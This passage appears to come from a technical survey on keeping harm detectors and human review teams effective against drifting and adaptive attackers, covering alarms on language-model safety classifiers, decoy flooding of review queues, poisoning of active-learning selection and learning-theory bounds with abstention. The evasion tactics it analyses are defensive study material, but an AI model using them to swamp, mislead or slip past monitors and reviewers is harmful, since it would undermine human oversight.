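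The guesses do little to shorten these delays when harm is rare. Suppose a second model recognises half of the 200 misses and wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign cases, or 989 a day. Nine in ten of its flags are then wrong, and using its guesses in the corrected estimate reduces the variance by less than 5%. Making its flags a separate stratum and dividing the 2,000 reviews between the strata to minimise the variance would cut it by almost half. A model that finds some missed attacks is therefore more useful for choosing what to review than for filling in missing labels.

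If the same attacks fool the second model, its guesses carry no information about them. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) shows that when predictions are uninformative, an estimate needs as many human labels as it would with ordinary sampling. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that corrected model judgements have the largest advantage over human labels alone when the rate being estimated is near 50%, which is far from the rates of missed attacks here.

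### Drift alarms without labels

Some alarms use no new human labels until they go off. In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) monitor safety classifiers, which label the prompts and responses of a language-model application safe or unsafe. They train small models, called probes, to estimate whether a classifier's verdict is wrong from its internal activations. They use separate probes for safe and unsafe verdicts, because wrong safe verdicts are false negatives and wrong unsafe verdicts are false positives. The system raises an alarm when the number of probable errors stays above its normal level.

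One test of the alarm used a classifier called Llama-Guard-3 and ten categories of harmful content left out of the probes' training. In each of 100 attack runs, one category's share of traffic rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 cases. The alarm went off in all 100, when the new category made up a median of 11.5% of traffic, but also in 14 of 90 runs without an attack. A standard test for changes in the classifier's scores also detected all 100 attacks, slightly later (at 13.4%) but with no false alarms in the 90 runs without one.

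At the invented service, 11.5% of traffic would be 115,000 cases a day, while the fall in recall from 95% to 80% involves only 150 a day, or 0.015% of traffic. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about attacks this rare. The drift was also simulated, and nobody chose the harmful cases to evade the probes.

Sandoval and Topcu also introduced attacks one after another, updating the alarm's baseline for normal traffic after each successful repair. Two of the five sequences ended with a new attack category that set off no alarm. Because their system relies on alarms to trigger human audits, these attacks produced no labels, and the operator could not have confirmed whether they were harmless. A small random audit that ran regardless of alarms would have given some of those cases a chance of review.

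## Adversaries who respond to the detector and its reviewers

The direction of adversarial drift depends on the defence. Suppose two payment services face the same fraudsters, and one flags large payments while the other flags payments from new accounts. When customers of both services buy more gifts in December, both services experience the same natural drift. But the fraudsters switch to smaller payments at the first service and to older accounts at the second.

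*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) points out that learning methods designed for drift allow data to change over time, but not in response to the classifier. A detector's good record against natural drift is therefore weak evidence that it will do well against attackers. In Atif and Ali's network tests, XGBoost did better than RoBERTa on a new network but worse against altered attacks.

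Attackers can alter a case until its score falls, fill the review queue with decoys, or influence which cases reviewers label and therefore what the detector learns.

### A game between spammers and a filter

Dalvi and colleagues model spam detection as a game between an operator and an attacker. The operator loses utility with each missed spam message and much more with each legitimate message blocked. The attacker gains utility when spam gets through but loses some with each alteration, so altering a message is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the smallest loss needed to get it past the detector. In the experiments, the attacker gained 20 for each message that got through and lost 1 for each word changed.

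The operator moves first, training a filter on unaltered messages. The attacker then makes the best response to that filter, and the operator builds a second filter that anticipates this response. To do so, the operator recalculates how often each message x′ will occur among spam:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every message x that the attacker would send as x′.

If 0.1% of spam already looks like a certain harmless message and the attacker disguises another 3% to look like it, 3.1% of spam will look like that message.

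The test data were 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. The filter used naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from individual words.

| Attacker's changes | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the anticipating filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Words replaced by synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When spammers added words, the anticipating filter also blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter blocked two. If spammers nearly always disguise their messages, a message that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate.

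The near-complete recovery depends on each side knowing the other's costs and on the attacker knowing the first filter exactly. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call perfect knowledge of the classifier unrealistic. Real attackers usually know less, but so do real operators, who would have to guess what an alteration costs the attacker.

Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue for many rounds, and it never reached a stable state. Once spammers had filled their messages with innocent words, the next filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam. When the spammers dropped those words, the next filter treated them as innocent again. The filter's average utility alternated between two values.

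### When repeated retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a condition under which such cycles die out. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data it is meant to predict. Let D(θ) be the distribution of cases that results when the operator uses a detector with parameters θ. Each retraining fits the next detector to the cases that the current one provokes:

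θ_{t+1} = the θ with the lowest expected loss on D(θ_t).

A detector is stable if retraining on the cases it provokes gives the same detector again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable detector if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the detector. Changing the parameters by some amount shifts the distribution by at most ε times that amount, where the shift is the average distance that cases must move to turn the old distribution into the new one. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, so a large γ means the loss rises steeply away from the best parameters. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or data change. Each retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable detector by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1 when the condition holds.

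In an invented example, a detector looks for payments near €θ, the average size of last month's frauds, and the fraudsters change the size of their payments in the opposite direction to θ. With squared error, γ equals β, so repeated retraining converges if the fraudsters shift their payments by less than €1 for each €1 change in θ. The table shows θ over five months.

| Fraudsters' shift for each €1 change in θ | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
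|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.50 | €500 | €350 | €425 | €388 | €406 |
| €1.00 | €500 | €300 | €500 | €300 | €500 |
| €1.20 | €500 | €280 | €544 | €227 | €607 |

The stable value is €400 in every row, but only the first row approaches it.

Attackers may break the condition because they can adapt easily. Perdomo and colleagues simulate loan applicants who alter their data to look more creditworthy, and halving the cost of an alteration in their model doubles ε. Attackers may also switch methods all at once. If a gang has two methods of fraud and abandons one as soon as the other pays slightly better, a tiny change in the detector can move every attack, and no finite ε describes the response. In a toy example with such a jump, Perdomo and colleagues show that no stable point exists and retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

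The theorem also requires that the same detector produce the same distribution whenever the operator uses it. Attackers who have bought a new tool since last year will respond to the same detector differently. The loss of a neural network is also generally not strongly convex, so it has no positive γ. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that convergence is not guaranteed if any one of the assumptions fails.

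Even an operator who meets all of the theorem's conditions needs a lot of data. The finite-sample version halves the permitted ε and requires, at every retraining, a random sample whose size grows exponentially with the number of features. It therefore does not apply to a malware detector that has 10,000 features and receives 400 labels a month, chosen by uncertainty rather than at random.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. In the second row of the table, a detector trained on all the months so far would go from €500 to €300 to €400 and stay there. This is a reason to keep old labels, even though they dilute new ones.

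Stability is a modest goal, because a detector that misses half of all attacks can be stable if the attackers are satisfied with that success rate.

### Does abstention make evasion harder?

An altered case might look odd enough for the detector to refer it to a reviewer instead of giving a wrong verdict. Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that such referrals help less than one might expect.

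Suppose an attacker can alter a case by at most a distance r. An ordinary classifier is robust on that case if it gives the right verdict on the original and on every altered version within r. A classifier that can abstain must still classify the original correctly, but on each altered version it may either give the right verdict or abstain.

Tramèr shows how to turn an abstaining classifier that is robust at distance r into an ordinary one that is robust at distance r/2. If the abstaining classifier labels an input, the new classifier returns the same label. If it abstains, the new classifier searches all points within r/2 of the input for one that the abstaining classifier does label, and returns that label.

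To see why this works, suppose the original case is at 10 on a line and r is 4. The attacker moves it by r/2, to 12, where the classifier abstains. The search covers everything from 10 to 14, so it must find a verdict, because it includes the original. Any verdict it finds must be right, because every point searched is within 4 of the original.

Conversely, an ordinary classifier that is robust at distance r/2 becomes an abstaining classifier that is robust at r if it abstains whenever it would classify some input within r/2 differently. Ignoring computing time, the option to abstain therefore doubles the distance at which a classifier can be robust.

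The search is infeasible for most neural networks, so Tramèr uses the result to check whether published claims are plausible. He examined 14 defences for image classifiers that reject altered inputs, and the claims for 12 of them implied an ordinary classifier far more robust than any then known. For one defence, the claimed robust accuracy was 75% at a distance of 2.9. This implies that a classifier without abstention could reach 75% at half that distance, 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Most of these defences had been tested only against fixed attacks, not attacks designed against the specific defence, and later researchers broke many of them.

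The theorem applies only if the size of an alteration behaves like a distance, which is natural for small changes to pixels but much less so for rewritten malware or a fraudster's change of account. It also counts every abstention on an altered case as a success, which a team that can review only 2,000 cases a day cannot do. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (2025) points out that altered inputs can also change which reviewer receives a case, so referral may not even lead to a good review.

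### Flooding the review queue

Suppose a detector refers 2,000 cases a day, 500 of them harmful, and reviewers have just enough time to examine them all. Attackers then add 8,000 harmless decoys a day to occupy the reviewers. If nobody can distinguish the decoys from the other referrals, the reviewers can do no better than pick 2,000 of the 10,000 cases at random, and on average they reach 100 of the 500 harmful ones (2,000 × 500 / 10,000).

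The 8,000 unreviewed referrals contain 400 harmful cases, 1,200 from ordinary customers and 6,400 decoys. Allowing them all lets the 400 harmful cases through, while blocking them all turns away the 1,200 customers. An adjustable threshold would keep the number of referrals at 2,000, but it could not ensure that those were the right cases to review.

The detector's recall on a labelled sample would be the same as before the flood, even though reviewers stop 80% fewer threats.

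Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, call this an informational denial-of-service attack. They model the security staff of an industrial plant, including how stress affects their work, and train a system to make some categories of alert less noticeable so that the staff can finish inspecting the others. In simulations, this reduced the risk from such attacks by up to 20%. The result is encouraging, but it depends on simulated staff, and some of the alerts the system plays down will be real.

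The attackers' own costs may offer better protection. Huang and Zhu describe an attacker's dilemma in which the most destructive floods cost more than the attacker can bear. In the invented example, D decoys let 500 × D / (2,000 + D) harmful cases escape review.

| Decoys | Harmful cases that escape review | Additional decoys per additional escape |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 250 | 8 |
| 8,000 | 400 | 40 |
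| 16,000 | 444 | 180 |

Flooding reviewers with decoys is cheapest for an attacker when the team is already near capacity, and adding more decoys soon gains the attacker little. If a successful case is worth less than €8 to the attacker, raising the cost of a decoy from one cent to one euro would make most decoys unprofitable.

Many security teams have far more alerts than they can handle even before anyone attacks them. *Cutting the Fuse* (2025) reports that a typical company's security centre receives more than 17,000 alerts a week, of which over 51% are false positives. Attackers who can see the backlog could time their attacks to suit it. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) models this as a game in which the attacker observes the pending alerts before acting, and the defender then investigates alerts within a fixed budget.

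### Distorting what reviewers label

A flood of decoys also affects retraining, even if every label is correct. On the day with 8,000 decoys, reviewers label 100 harmful and 1,900 harmless cases. The harmful share of such cases has fallen from 25% before the flood to 5%. A detector retrained on the new labels will learn the lower figure, which is correct while the decoys keep coming but far too low once they stop.

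Active learning adds another weakness because its selection rule is predictable. With uncertainty sampling, anyone who can place cases near the decision boundary can partly control what reviewers label. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, says this helps the adversary. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) calls for active-learning systems designed to account for attacks on the selection step.

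Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, measured the effect in a small experiment. (This is a different Miller from the one who led the VirusTotal study, and a different paper from Lowd and Meek's of the same title.) A linear classifier learned to tell handwritten fives from sixes, requesting one label at a time. In each round, a simulated attacker added one unlabelled image that uncertainty sampling would select but that would teach the classifier as little as possible. The labels followed a consistent rule and contained no deliberate errors.

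Uncertainty sampling was the best selection rule tested without the attacker but the worst with it, because it chose the planted image every time. The damage faded after about 15 labels on simpler two-dimensional data but lasted much longer on the digits. The attacker had all the information available to the classifier, including its training data and current decision boundary, so the experiment probably exaggerates what an outsider could do.

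### Defences and what they cost

Miller, Hu and colleagues found that a mixed selection rule protected well against the attack and lost little accuracy when there was no attack. The rule used uncertainty sampling for some choices and, for the rest, picked the case expected to improve the classifier most. Purely random selection also resisted the attack but was less accurate without one.

This indirectly supports reserving some reviews for randomly chosen cases. Attackers who know the selection rule can influence a random draw only by sending more cases, so the reserve protects the training data and the estimate of missed threats. It does not protect the review queue. If the team in the flooding example moved 200 of its 2,000 daily reviews to random cases that the detector had not flagged, about 50 of the 500 harmful referrals would go unreviewed on an ordinary day. During the flood, the number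 of harmful referrals reviewed would fall from 100 to 90.

Limiting reviews per account protects the queue more directly. Suppose the 8,000 decoys come from 400 accounts, each remaining referral comes from a different account, and the limit is one review per account per day. Reviewers then choose among 2,400 cases and reach 417 harmful cases instead of 100. If the attackers have 8,000 accounts, the limit achieves nothing, so its value depends on how hard accounts are to obtain. The limit can also hide real threats, for instance when criminals take over the account of a large business that produces many referrals every day.

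*Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) proposes a softer limit called a token bucket. Each alert uses up a token, and tokens accumulate at a steady rate up to a maximum, so a short burst gets through but a long flood does not. Because this limit could discard important alerts, the paper combines it with a check for alerts that fit together as steps of one attack.

An operator can also vary the detector's threshold at random, so that an attacker learns less from one attempt about how the next will go. Identical customers then get different treatment, and on any given day the threshold is usually not the best one. This defence also needs a limit on attempts, because a case with a 30% chance of passing each time has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). Tramèr leaves open whether randomness can make classifiers more robust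 at all, and warns that such defences are notoriously hard to evaluate.

### How long a new attack goes unanswered

Faster updates shorten the time an attack works. The update delay runs from when a new attack first appears to when a detector that recognises it is released, and an operator can estimate each part separately.

Suppose a new attack gets 150 harmful cases a day past the invented service, which handles 1,000,000 cases a day. In the first column below, the detector is unsure about a few other cases of the same attack and refers them, so reviewers see one within a day. In the second, the detector confidently labels every case of the attack benign, so only the 200 reviews a day reserved for randomly chosen cases can find one. For simplicity, assume one label is enough for retraining to work.

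| Average delay in days | Some cases referred | All cases labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
| Until a reviewer labels the first case | 1 | 33 |
| Until the next monthly update | 15 | 15 |
| Testing and release | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 50 |
| Total with daily updates | 3.5 | 35.5 |

Daily updates would cut the number of harmful cases that get through from 2,700 to 525 in the first column, but only from 7,500 to 5,325 in the second, because retraining more often does little to stop an attack that no reviewer has seen.

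How often an attack works also depends on how quickly attackers find a new method after an update blocks the old one. If this takes 14 days, an attack of the first kind works 56% of the time with monthly updates (18 days out of 32) and 20% of the time with daily ones (3.5 out of 17.5). If it takes two days, the attack works 64% of the time even with daily updates.

A flood of decoys also lengthens the delay in getting labels. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models each label as available only after the case has passed through the review queue. If reviewers work in order of arrival, 8,000 decoys ahead of the first informative case would add four days to the 3.5-day delay, more than doubling it.

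Some systems can respond to new attacks without retraining. Kath and colleagues describe one for language-model prompts in which reviewers add new attacks to a reference collection that the detector uses. An addition can take effect before the next model update, but reviewers still have to label the first example of the attack.

Updating the detector daily also carries risks, because each update leaves less time for testing and depends on fewer labels. One day of decoys can therefore have more influence on the updated detector. If attackers overreact to each new detector, as in the last row of the payment example, retraining more often only makes the swings come faster.

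## What can be proved when threats drift

Any guarantee about a detector's accuracy under drift needs some limit on what can change. If attackers could change everything about their attacks overnight, old labels would be useless and nobody could prove anything about the detector's accuracy. Some theories assume that the boundary between harmful and benign cases moves slowly. Others allow attackers to send any cases but assume the boundary stays fixed.

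### Too few labels or stale labels

A learner picks its detector from a class of rules, and a more flexible class requires more labels. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of cases that the rules can flag or allow in every possible combination. If each rule flags all payments above some threshold, a payment of €50 can get either verdict, depending on the threshold. But no threshold flags a payment of €50 and allows one of €80, so d is 1. For linear rules such as Drebin's, d is one more than the number of features.

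Suppose reviewers label b randomly chosen cases a day, and engineers train the detector on the last w days of labels. If the true rule never changed, the error rate would be roughly d/(bw). If the correct verdict changes for a share D of cases each day, the oldest labels are out of date for up to Dw of cases. Together, and ignoring constants and logarithms,

error ≈ d/(bw) + Dw.

A longer window contains more labels, but more of them are stale. The sum of the two terms is smallest when they are equal, at w = √(d/(bD)), where it is 2√(dD/b).

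Suppose d is 10 at the invented service with 1,000,000 cases a day, reviewers label 2,000 random cases a day, and attackers find a new disguise for 150 of their cases each day. D is then 0.015%.

| Window | Error from too few labels | Error from stale labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.50% | 0.02% | 0.52% |
| 3 days | 0.17% | 0.05% | 0.21% |
| 6 days | 0.08% | 0.09% | 0.17% |
| 12 days | 0.04% | 0.18% | 0.22% |
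| 30 days | 0.02% | 0.45% | 0.47% |

The best window is about six days, with an error rate of 0.17%. That rate allows 1,730 wrong verdicts a day, more than the 1,000 a detector would make by labelling everything benign. Lowering the number of wrong verdicts to 500 a day would take 24,000 random reviews a day, twelve times the budget, because the error falls only with the square root of the number of labels.

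The estimate is even less useful for large models. At 400 random labels a month, a linear detector with 10,000 features would need more than two years of labels before the first term fell below 100%. Real detectors learn much faster, so the formula is a better guide to the trade-off between labels and drift than to the error rate.

Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, assume that cases come independently from one fixed distribution and only the true rule changes. They prove that if the learner sees every label and the rule changes by Δ per case, the error rate is of order √(dΔ), apart from a logarithmic factor. With b random labels a day, the rule changes by D/b between labels, so this bound agrees with the estimate above.

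An older lower bound applies to linear rules. If the drift exceeds a constant times ε²/d, then for any learning method, some sequence of changes pushes its error above ε. Halving the guaranteed error therefore requires drift to be four times slower.

An operator would not know D, but the method of Hanneke and colleagues does not need it to choose a window. It extends the window back in time as long as some rule in the class makes at most roughly d errors on the labels in it. When no single rule fits any more, the older labels are probably stale. Rare sudden jumps are also tolerable, since each adds about one training batch of mistakes in their analysis of linear rules.

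### Choosing the labels under slow drift

Hanneke and colleagues also let the learner choose which cases are labelled. For one class of linear rules, it can keep its error near √(dΔ) while requesting labels for only about that share of cases. At the service, Δ is 0.015% divided by a million, which gives about 39 labels and 39 wrong verdicts a day. The logarithmic factor in the label bound raises the number of labels to about 3,500, before unknown constants, which still looks far better than random labelling.

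The improvement depends on strong assumptions. The cases must be spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, and the true rule must always be a flat cut through its centre. Two nearly identical cuts then disagree almost entirely about cases close to both, so the learner can safely use uncertainty sampling, asking for labels only in a narrow band around its current boundary. These assumptions make confident errors far from the boundary very rare, so they do not fit malware that the detector confidently labels benign.

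For general classes, their method requests a label whenever the rules that remain plausible disagree about a case. The number of requests then depends on the disagreement coefficient, which compares the share of disputed cases with how far the plausible rules are from the true one. If each plausible rule is wrong about only 0.01% of cases, but each about different ones, half of the traffic could be disputed. The coefficient would then be 5,000, and the method would request half a million labels a day. The method does not limit requests to a review budget.

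### Cases that an attacker inserts

Slow drift poorly describes attackers who can send a completely new kind of case at any time. Such attackers can defeat even the simplest learner. Suppose the true threshold for fraud lies between €0 and €100. The attacker sends a payment of €50, then one at the midpoint of the range where the threshold could still lie, and so on. If the attacker can predict the detector's verdicts and chose the true threshold to contradict them, every verdict will be wrong.

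With amounts in whole cents, the mistakes stop after about 13, because each one rules out half of the 10,000 possible thresholds. In general, a learner that starts with N possible rules and always sides with the majority of those remaining makes at most log₂ N mistakes. For a linear detector with 10,000 features and 16-bit weights, that limit is about 160,000. With unlimited precision there is no limit, even for threshold rules, whose VC dimension is only 1. A small VC dimension therefore no longer limits the learner's mistakes when an attacker picks the cases.

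Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, showed that abstention can restore the protection. Their protocol works as follows:

1. The adversary chooses the true rule, from a class the learner knows, and a distribution of ordinary cases. These ordinary cases are called clean, though some of them may be harmful.
2. In each round, either a new clean case arrives or the adversary inserts a case of its choice. The learner does not know which has happened.
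3. The learner labels the case harmful or benign, or abstains.
4. The learner sees the correct label.

The learner's errors are wrong verdicts on any case, clean or inserted, and abstentions on clean cases, which are called false abstentions. The adversary can insert any number of cases. If the learner knows the distribution of clean cases, the method of Goel and colleagues makes at most on the order of d² log T errors over T rounds.

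### Measuring what is still undecided

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improve this to d log T. Their learner keeps a set V of rules that its mistakes have not yet ruled out. V shatters a group of cases if it contains rules that give every combination of verdicts on them. Let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V shatters k randomly drawn clean cases, with ρ_0 = 1. For a single case, ρ_1 is the chance that the remaining rules disagree about it. The weighted shattering potential combines these probabilities:

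Θ(V) = Σ β^k ρ_k(V), summed from k = 0 to d.

For each new case, the learner splits V into the rules that call it harmful and those that call it benign, and calculates the potential Θ of each part. If both potentials exceed three-quarters of Θ(V), it abstains. Otherwise it gives the verdict of the part with the larger potential. After a mistake, it removes from V the rules that gave the wrong verdict.

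This limits mistakes because each one leaves at most three-quarters of the potential. The potential starts no higher than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, so there can be at most

d log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

mistakes, whatever the adversary does. The learner also rarely abstains on clean cases. Both parts of V can be large only if the new case belongs to unusually many shattered groups, and a randomly drawn clean case does so with probability at most 2/β.

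In the payment example, suppose β is one million and the thresholds still in V span a gap that contains a share g of clean payments. The potential is then 1 + βg. While g is above one in a million, the learner gives a verdict on every payment, and each mistake at least halves the gap. After about 20 mistakes, clean payments almost never fall inside the gap, and the learner starts to abstain there. An attacker can keep aiming at the gap but will mostly cause abstentions.

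For d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and β = T, the learner makes at most 480 mistakes and, on average, at most two false abstentions. Over a year at the invented service, the stream is 365 times as long, but the limit on mistakes rises only to about 685. These guarantees hold however many cases an attacker inserts, but the learner must know the exact distribution of clean cases.

### When the clean distribution is unknown

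Operators have records of past traffic, but attackers contributed to them. Estimating ρ_1 as a share of the recorded cases would be unsafe, because an attacker could make the undecided share look small by sending thousands of copies of one case.

Blanchard and colleagues therefore add up undecided groups of past cases instead of calculating shares. A group counts if the rules that fit all the other labels still allow every combination of verdicts on it, and a group of k cases adds β^k to the total. Copies of a case the learner has already seen do not dilute this total. Each new case can raise the total by a factor of at most 1 + β, while each mistake cuts it to at most three-quarters of its previous value. When β is small, the total takes many rounds to recover from one mistake, so the number of mistakes is at most roughly proportional to βT.

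The argument about false abstentions requires the clean cases to be exchangeable, which holds if they arrive in random order, even if they don't come from any distribution. In any history, at most about 2d/β cases would each make a basic version of the learner abstain if it arrived last. The latest of i clean cases is therefore one of these with probability at most 2d/(βi). With d = 10 and β = 0.003, this bound is about 7% after 100,000 clean cases and 0.7% after a million. A refined version of the learner gives older cases more weight, which removes a logarithmic factor from the bound on total false abstentions.

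If the adversary fixes all insertions in advance, the learner can keep mistakes to the order of T^a and false abstentions to the order of dT^(1−a), for any 0 ≤ a < 1. The table shows these orders of magnitude for d = 10 and T = 1,000,000.

| Setting | Mistakes | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1/4 | 32 | 316,000 |
| a = 1/2 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Balanced | 3,160 | 3,160 |
| a = 3/4 | 31,600 | 316 |

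In the balanced setting, both figures are of order √(dT). A learner that knows the clean distribution does much better, with limits of 480 mistakes and two expected false abstentions.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first result for every class with a finite VC dimension. Its balanced bound grows as T^(3/4), with a factor of d² on the false abstentions. In this example, the bound would exceed three million false abstentions for a stream of one million cases.

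Blanchard and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. They build a long series of blocks of cases, only one of which is clean, and the learner doesn't know which. In every block, new cases keep appearing on which any verdict risks a mistake. The learner can avoid that risk by abstaining, but it cannot tell in which block its abstentions will count against it. So for each d, there is a class of rules for which every learner makes either on the order of T^a mistakes or on the order of dT^(1−a) false abstentions.

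The bounds match in how they grow, but not in value. With the theorem's constants, the upper bound on mistakes in the balanced setting is about 21,500, while the lower bound is only about three errors in total. The upper bound also does not come with a practical algorithm. A history of a million cases contains more than 10⁵³ groups of ten, far too many to check one by one.

### Attackers who react to verdicts

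An oblivious adversary fixes every insertion in advance. An adaptive adversary chooses each insertion after seeing the learner's earlier verdicts and the earlier clean cases, which is closer to the behaviour of a fraudster who keeps trying until a payment goes through.

The limit of 480 mistakes also holds against adaptive adversaries if the learner knows the clean distribution. Without that knowledge, the proof fails because it relies on shuffling the clean cases while leaving the inserted ones in place, and an adaptive adversary would have inserted different cases after a different shuffle.

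Blanchard and colleagues use another method for classes with an extra structural property, such as linear rules. The bounds again trade T^a against T^(1−a), but with much larger factors. For linear rules with p features, the bound on mistakes also includes p⁵ log⁵ T. This is about 50 billion for ten features and a million cases, so the result shows only that learning becomes possible in a long enough stream. Yu and Blanchard left open whether a similar guarantee exists for every class with a finite VC dimension.

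All of these results also assume that the true rule never changes. They allow new kinds of attack, but two cases with identical features must always have the same correct label. A malware family that looks identical to benign apps would break this assumption, as would a change in what the operator counts as abuse. Over a year at the invented service, the balanced bound is on the order of 60,000 mistakes, or about 165 a day, which would be useful if the rule stayed the same all year. Hanneke and colleagues allow the rule to change but keep the distribution of inputs fixed, whereas a drifting threat can change both.

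### Labels that arrive only after a referral

Blanchard and colleagues normally let the learner see the correct label after every case. They also analyse censored feedback, where the learner sees a label only after giving a verdict, and obtain nearly the same bounds against oblivious adversaries. Their motivating example is a processor that predicts which branch of a program will run next.

The censored learner needs no labels after abstentions, but it has to find out about every mistake. An operator with silent errors cannot meet that requirement, because human reviewers label the cases on which the detector abstains and may never check its confident verdicts. Payment fraud is a partial exception, because cardholders eventually report many of the frauds that the system allowed.

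In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) study a learner that sees the correct label only when it abstains, which is the feedback reviewers give. They mention human review in security as one use. The learner has N candidate classifiers, each of which can give a verdict or abstain. The adversary can be adaptive, and the labels need not follow any fixed rule.

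The learner discards every candidate it has seen make a mistake. If the remaining candidates all agree on a case, it does what they do. If they disagree, it abstains with a small probability p to obtain a label, and otherwise gives one of their verdicts. The random abstentions add at most about pT referrals. A faulty candidate makes about 1/p mistakes, on average, before one of these abstentions exposes it, so the total number of mistakes is on the order of N/p, apart from a logarithmic factor.

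With ten candidates and p = 0.1%, the invented service would use up to 1,000 reviews a day on random referrals and could make about 10,000 mistakes before it had discarded all the faulty candidates. Doubling p would halve the mistakes and double the reviews. Gangrade and colleagues prove that this trade-off, T^μ mistakes against T^(1−μ) additional abstentions, is the best possible in T. If a candidate is wrong about once in every 1,000 cases of some kind, distinguishing it from a perfect one requires referring about 1,000 such cases.

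This model is the closest of these to a real review team, and it provides a mathematical reason for sending some disputed cases to reviewers at random. But it bounds the learner's abstentions only relative to those of the candidate that abstains least among those that make no mistakes over the whole period. Under drift, that candidate may abstain on nearly everything. If fraudsters disguise payments as every common kind of purchase, the only candidate without a mistake may be the one that refers all million cases a day, and the bound would then hold even if the learner referred them all too.

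Reviewers' errors also cause trouble, because one wrong label can eliminate a good candidate. In the experiments, all 600 candidates made mistakes, so Gangrade and colleagues discarded only those whose observed mistakes exceeded a tolerance. This worked well on image and gas-sensor data, but the proofs do not cover the tolerance and the data contained no adversary. The factor N is also a serious limitation, since the number of possible linear rules grows exponentially with the number of features. Gangrade and colleagues also give bounds that grow only with the logarithm of N, but against an adaptive adversary these grow faster with T.

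### Judging a whole batch at once

An operator who can wait for a full batch can compare its cases with one another before deciding. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser and colleagues, 2020) introduced this offline version. The learner has n labelled clean cases and a batch of n unlabelled new ones, some of which an attacker may have altered, and can abstain on any of the new cases.

Part of the analysis shows why few of these abstentions fall on clean cases. Suppose the learner applies one fixed rejection rule to 1,000 past clean cases and 1,000 new ones. The chance that the rule rejects none of the past cases but ten or more of the new ones is at most 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in 1,000, because a random split of the 2,000 cases would rarely put all the rejected ones in the new half. The same argument works for a learner that chooses among many rejection rules, but it gives a looser bound.

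Kalai and Kanade (2021) report in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* that the earlier method of Goldwasser and colleagues keeps the share of wrong verdicts to the order of √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, while rarely rejecting clean cases. No method can do better when the guarantee limits wrong verdicts and rejections of clean cases separately. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the learner needs the unlabelled new cases, so it cannot decide on each one as it arrives.

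Kalai and Kanade give every abstention a fixed cost c, where a wrong verdict costs 1. Their learner considers all the rules that fit the past labels and chooses its abstentions so that the cost under the worst of these rules is as low as possible. Simply abstaining whenever the past labels leave a case undecided would not work, because this can mean abstaining on the entire batch even if nothing has changed. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average cost per case is at most

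c × (share of cases altered) + (2d log₂(2n) + log₂(1/δ)) / n.

For d = 10, a million labelled cases, a batch of a million and δ = 5%, the second term is equivalent to about 420 wrong verdicts. If the attacker alters 10,000 cases and an abstention counts a tenth as much as a wrong verdict, the first term adds 1,000. Unlike the sequential models of Goel and of Blanchard, this model penalizes the operator for abstaining on an attacker's cases.

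But a million labels would take the service's reviewers 500 days, and the true rule would have to stay fixed throughout. With one day's 2,000 labels and a batch of the same size, the second term alone is 12% of cases.

### Free abstentions and a fixed number of reviews

None of these guarantees keeps the number of referrals within a review budget.

| Model | What can change | Labels the learner sees | Cost of abstaining |
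|---|---|---|---|
| Hanneke and colleagues | The true rule, slowly | All, or those it requests | No abstention |
| Blanchard and colleagues | Any number of inserted cases | All, or only after verdicts | Free on inserted cases |
| Gangrade and colleagues | Cases and labels | Only after abstentions | Counted relative to the best error-free candidate |
| Kalai and Kanade | Any share of one batch | Past clean cases only | Fixed cost per case |

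The difference matters most in the model of Blanchard and colleagues, where an attacker can cause unlimited abstentions without penalty to the learner. In practice, each abstention takes up a reviewer's time, so inserted cases could fill the queue even while the theorem held. Controlling the referral rate would protect the reviewers but force the detector to give verdicts on cases where the learner would have abstained. A mistake on such a case may barely reduce the potential, so the limit on mistakes no longer covers it.

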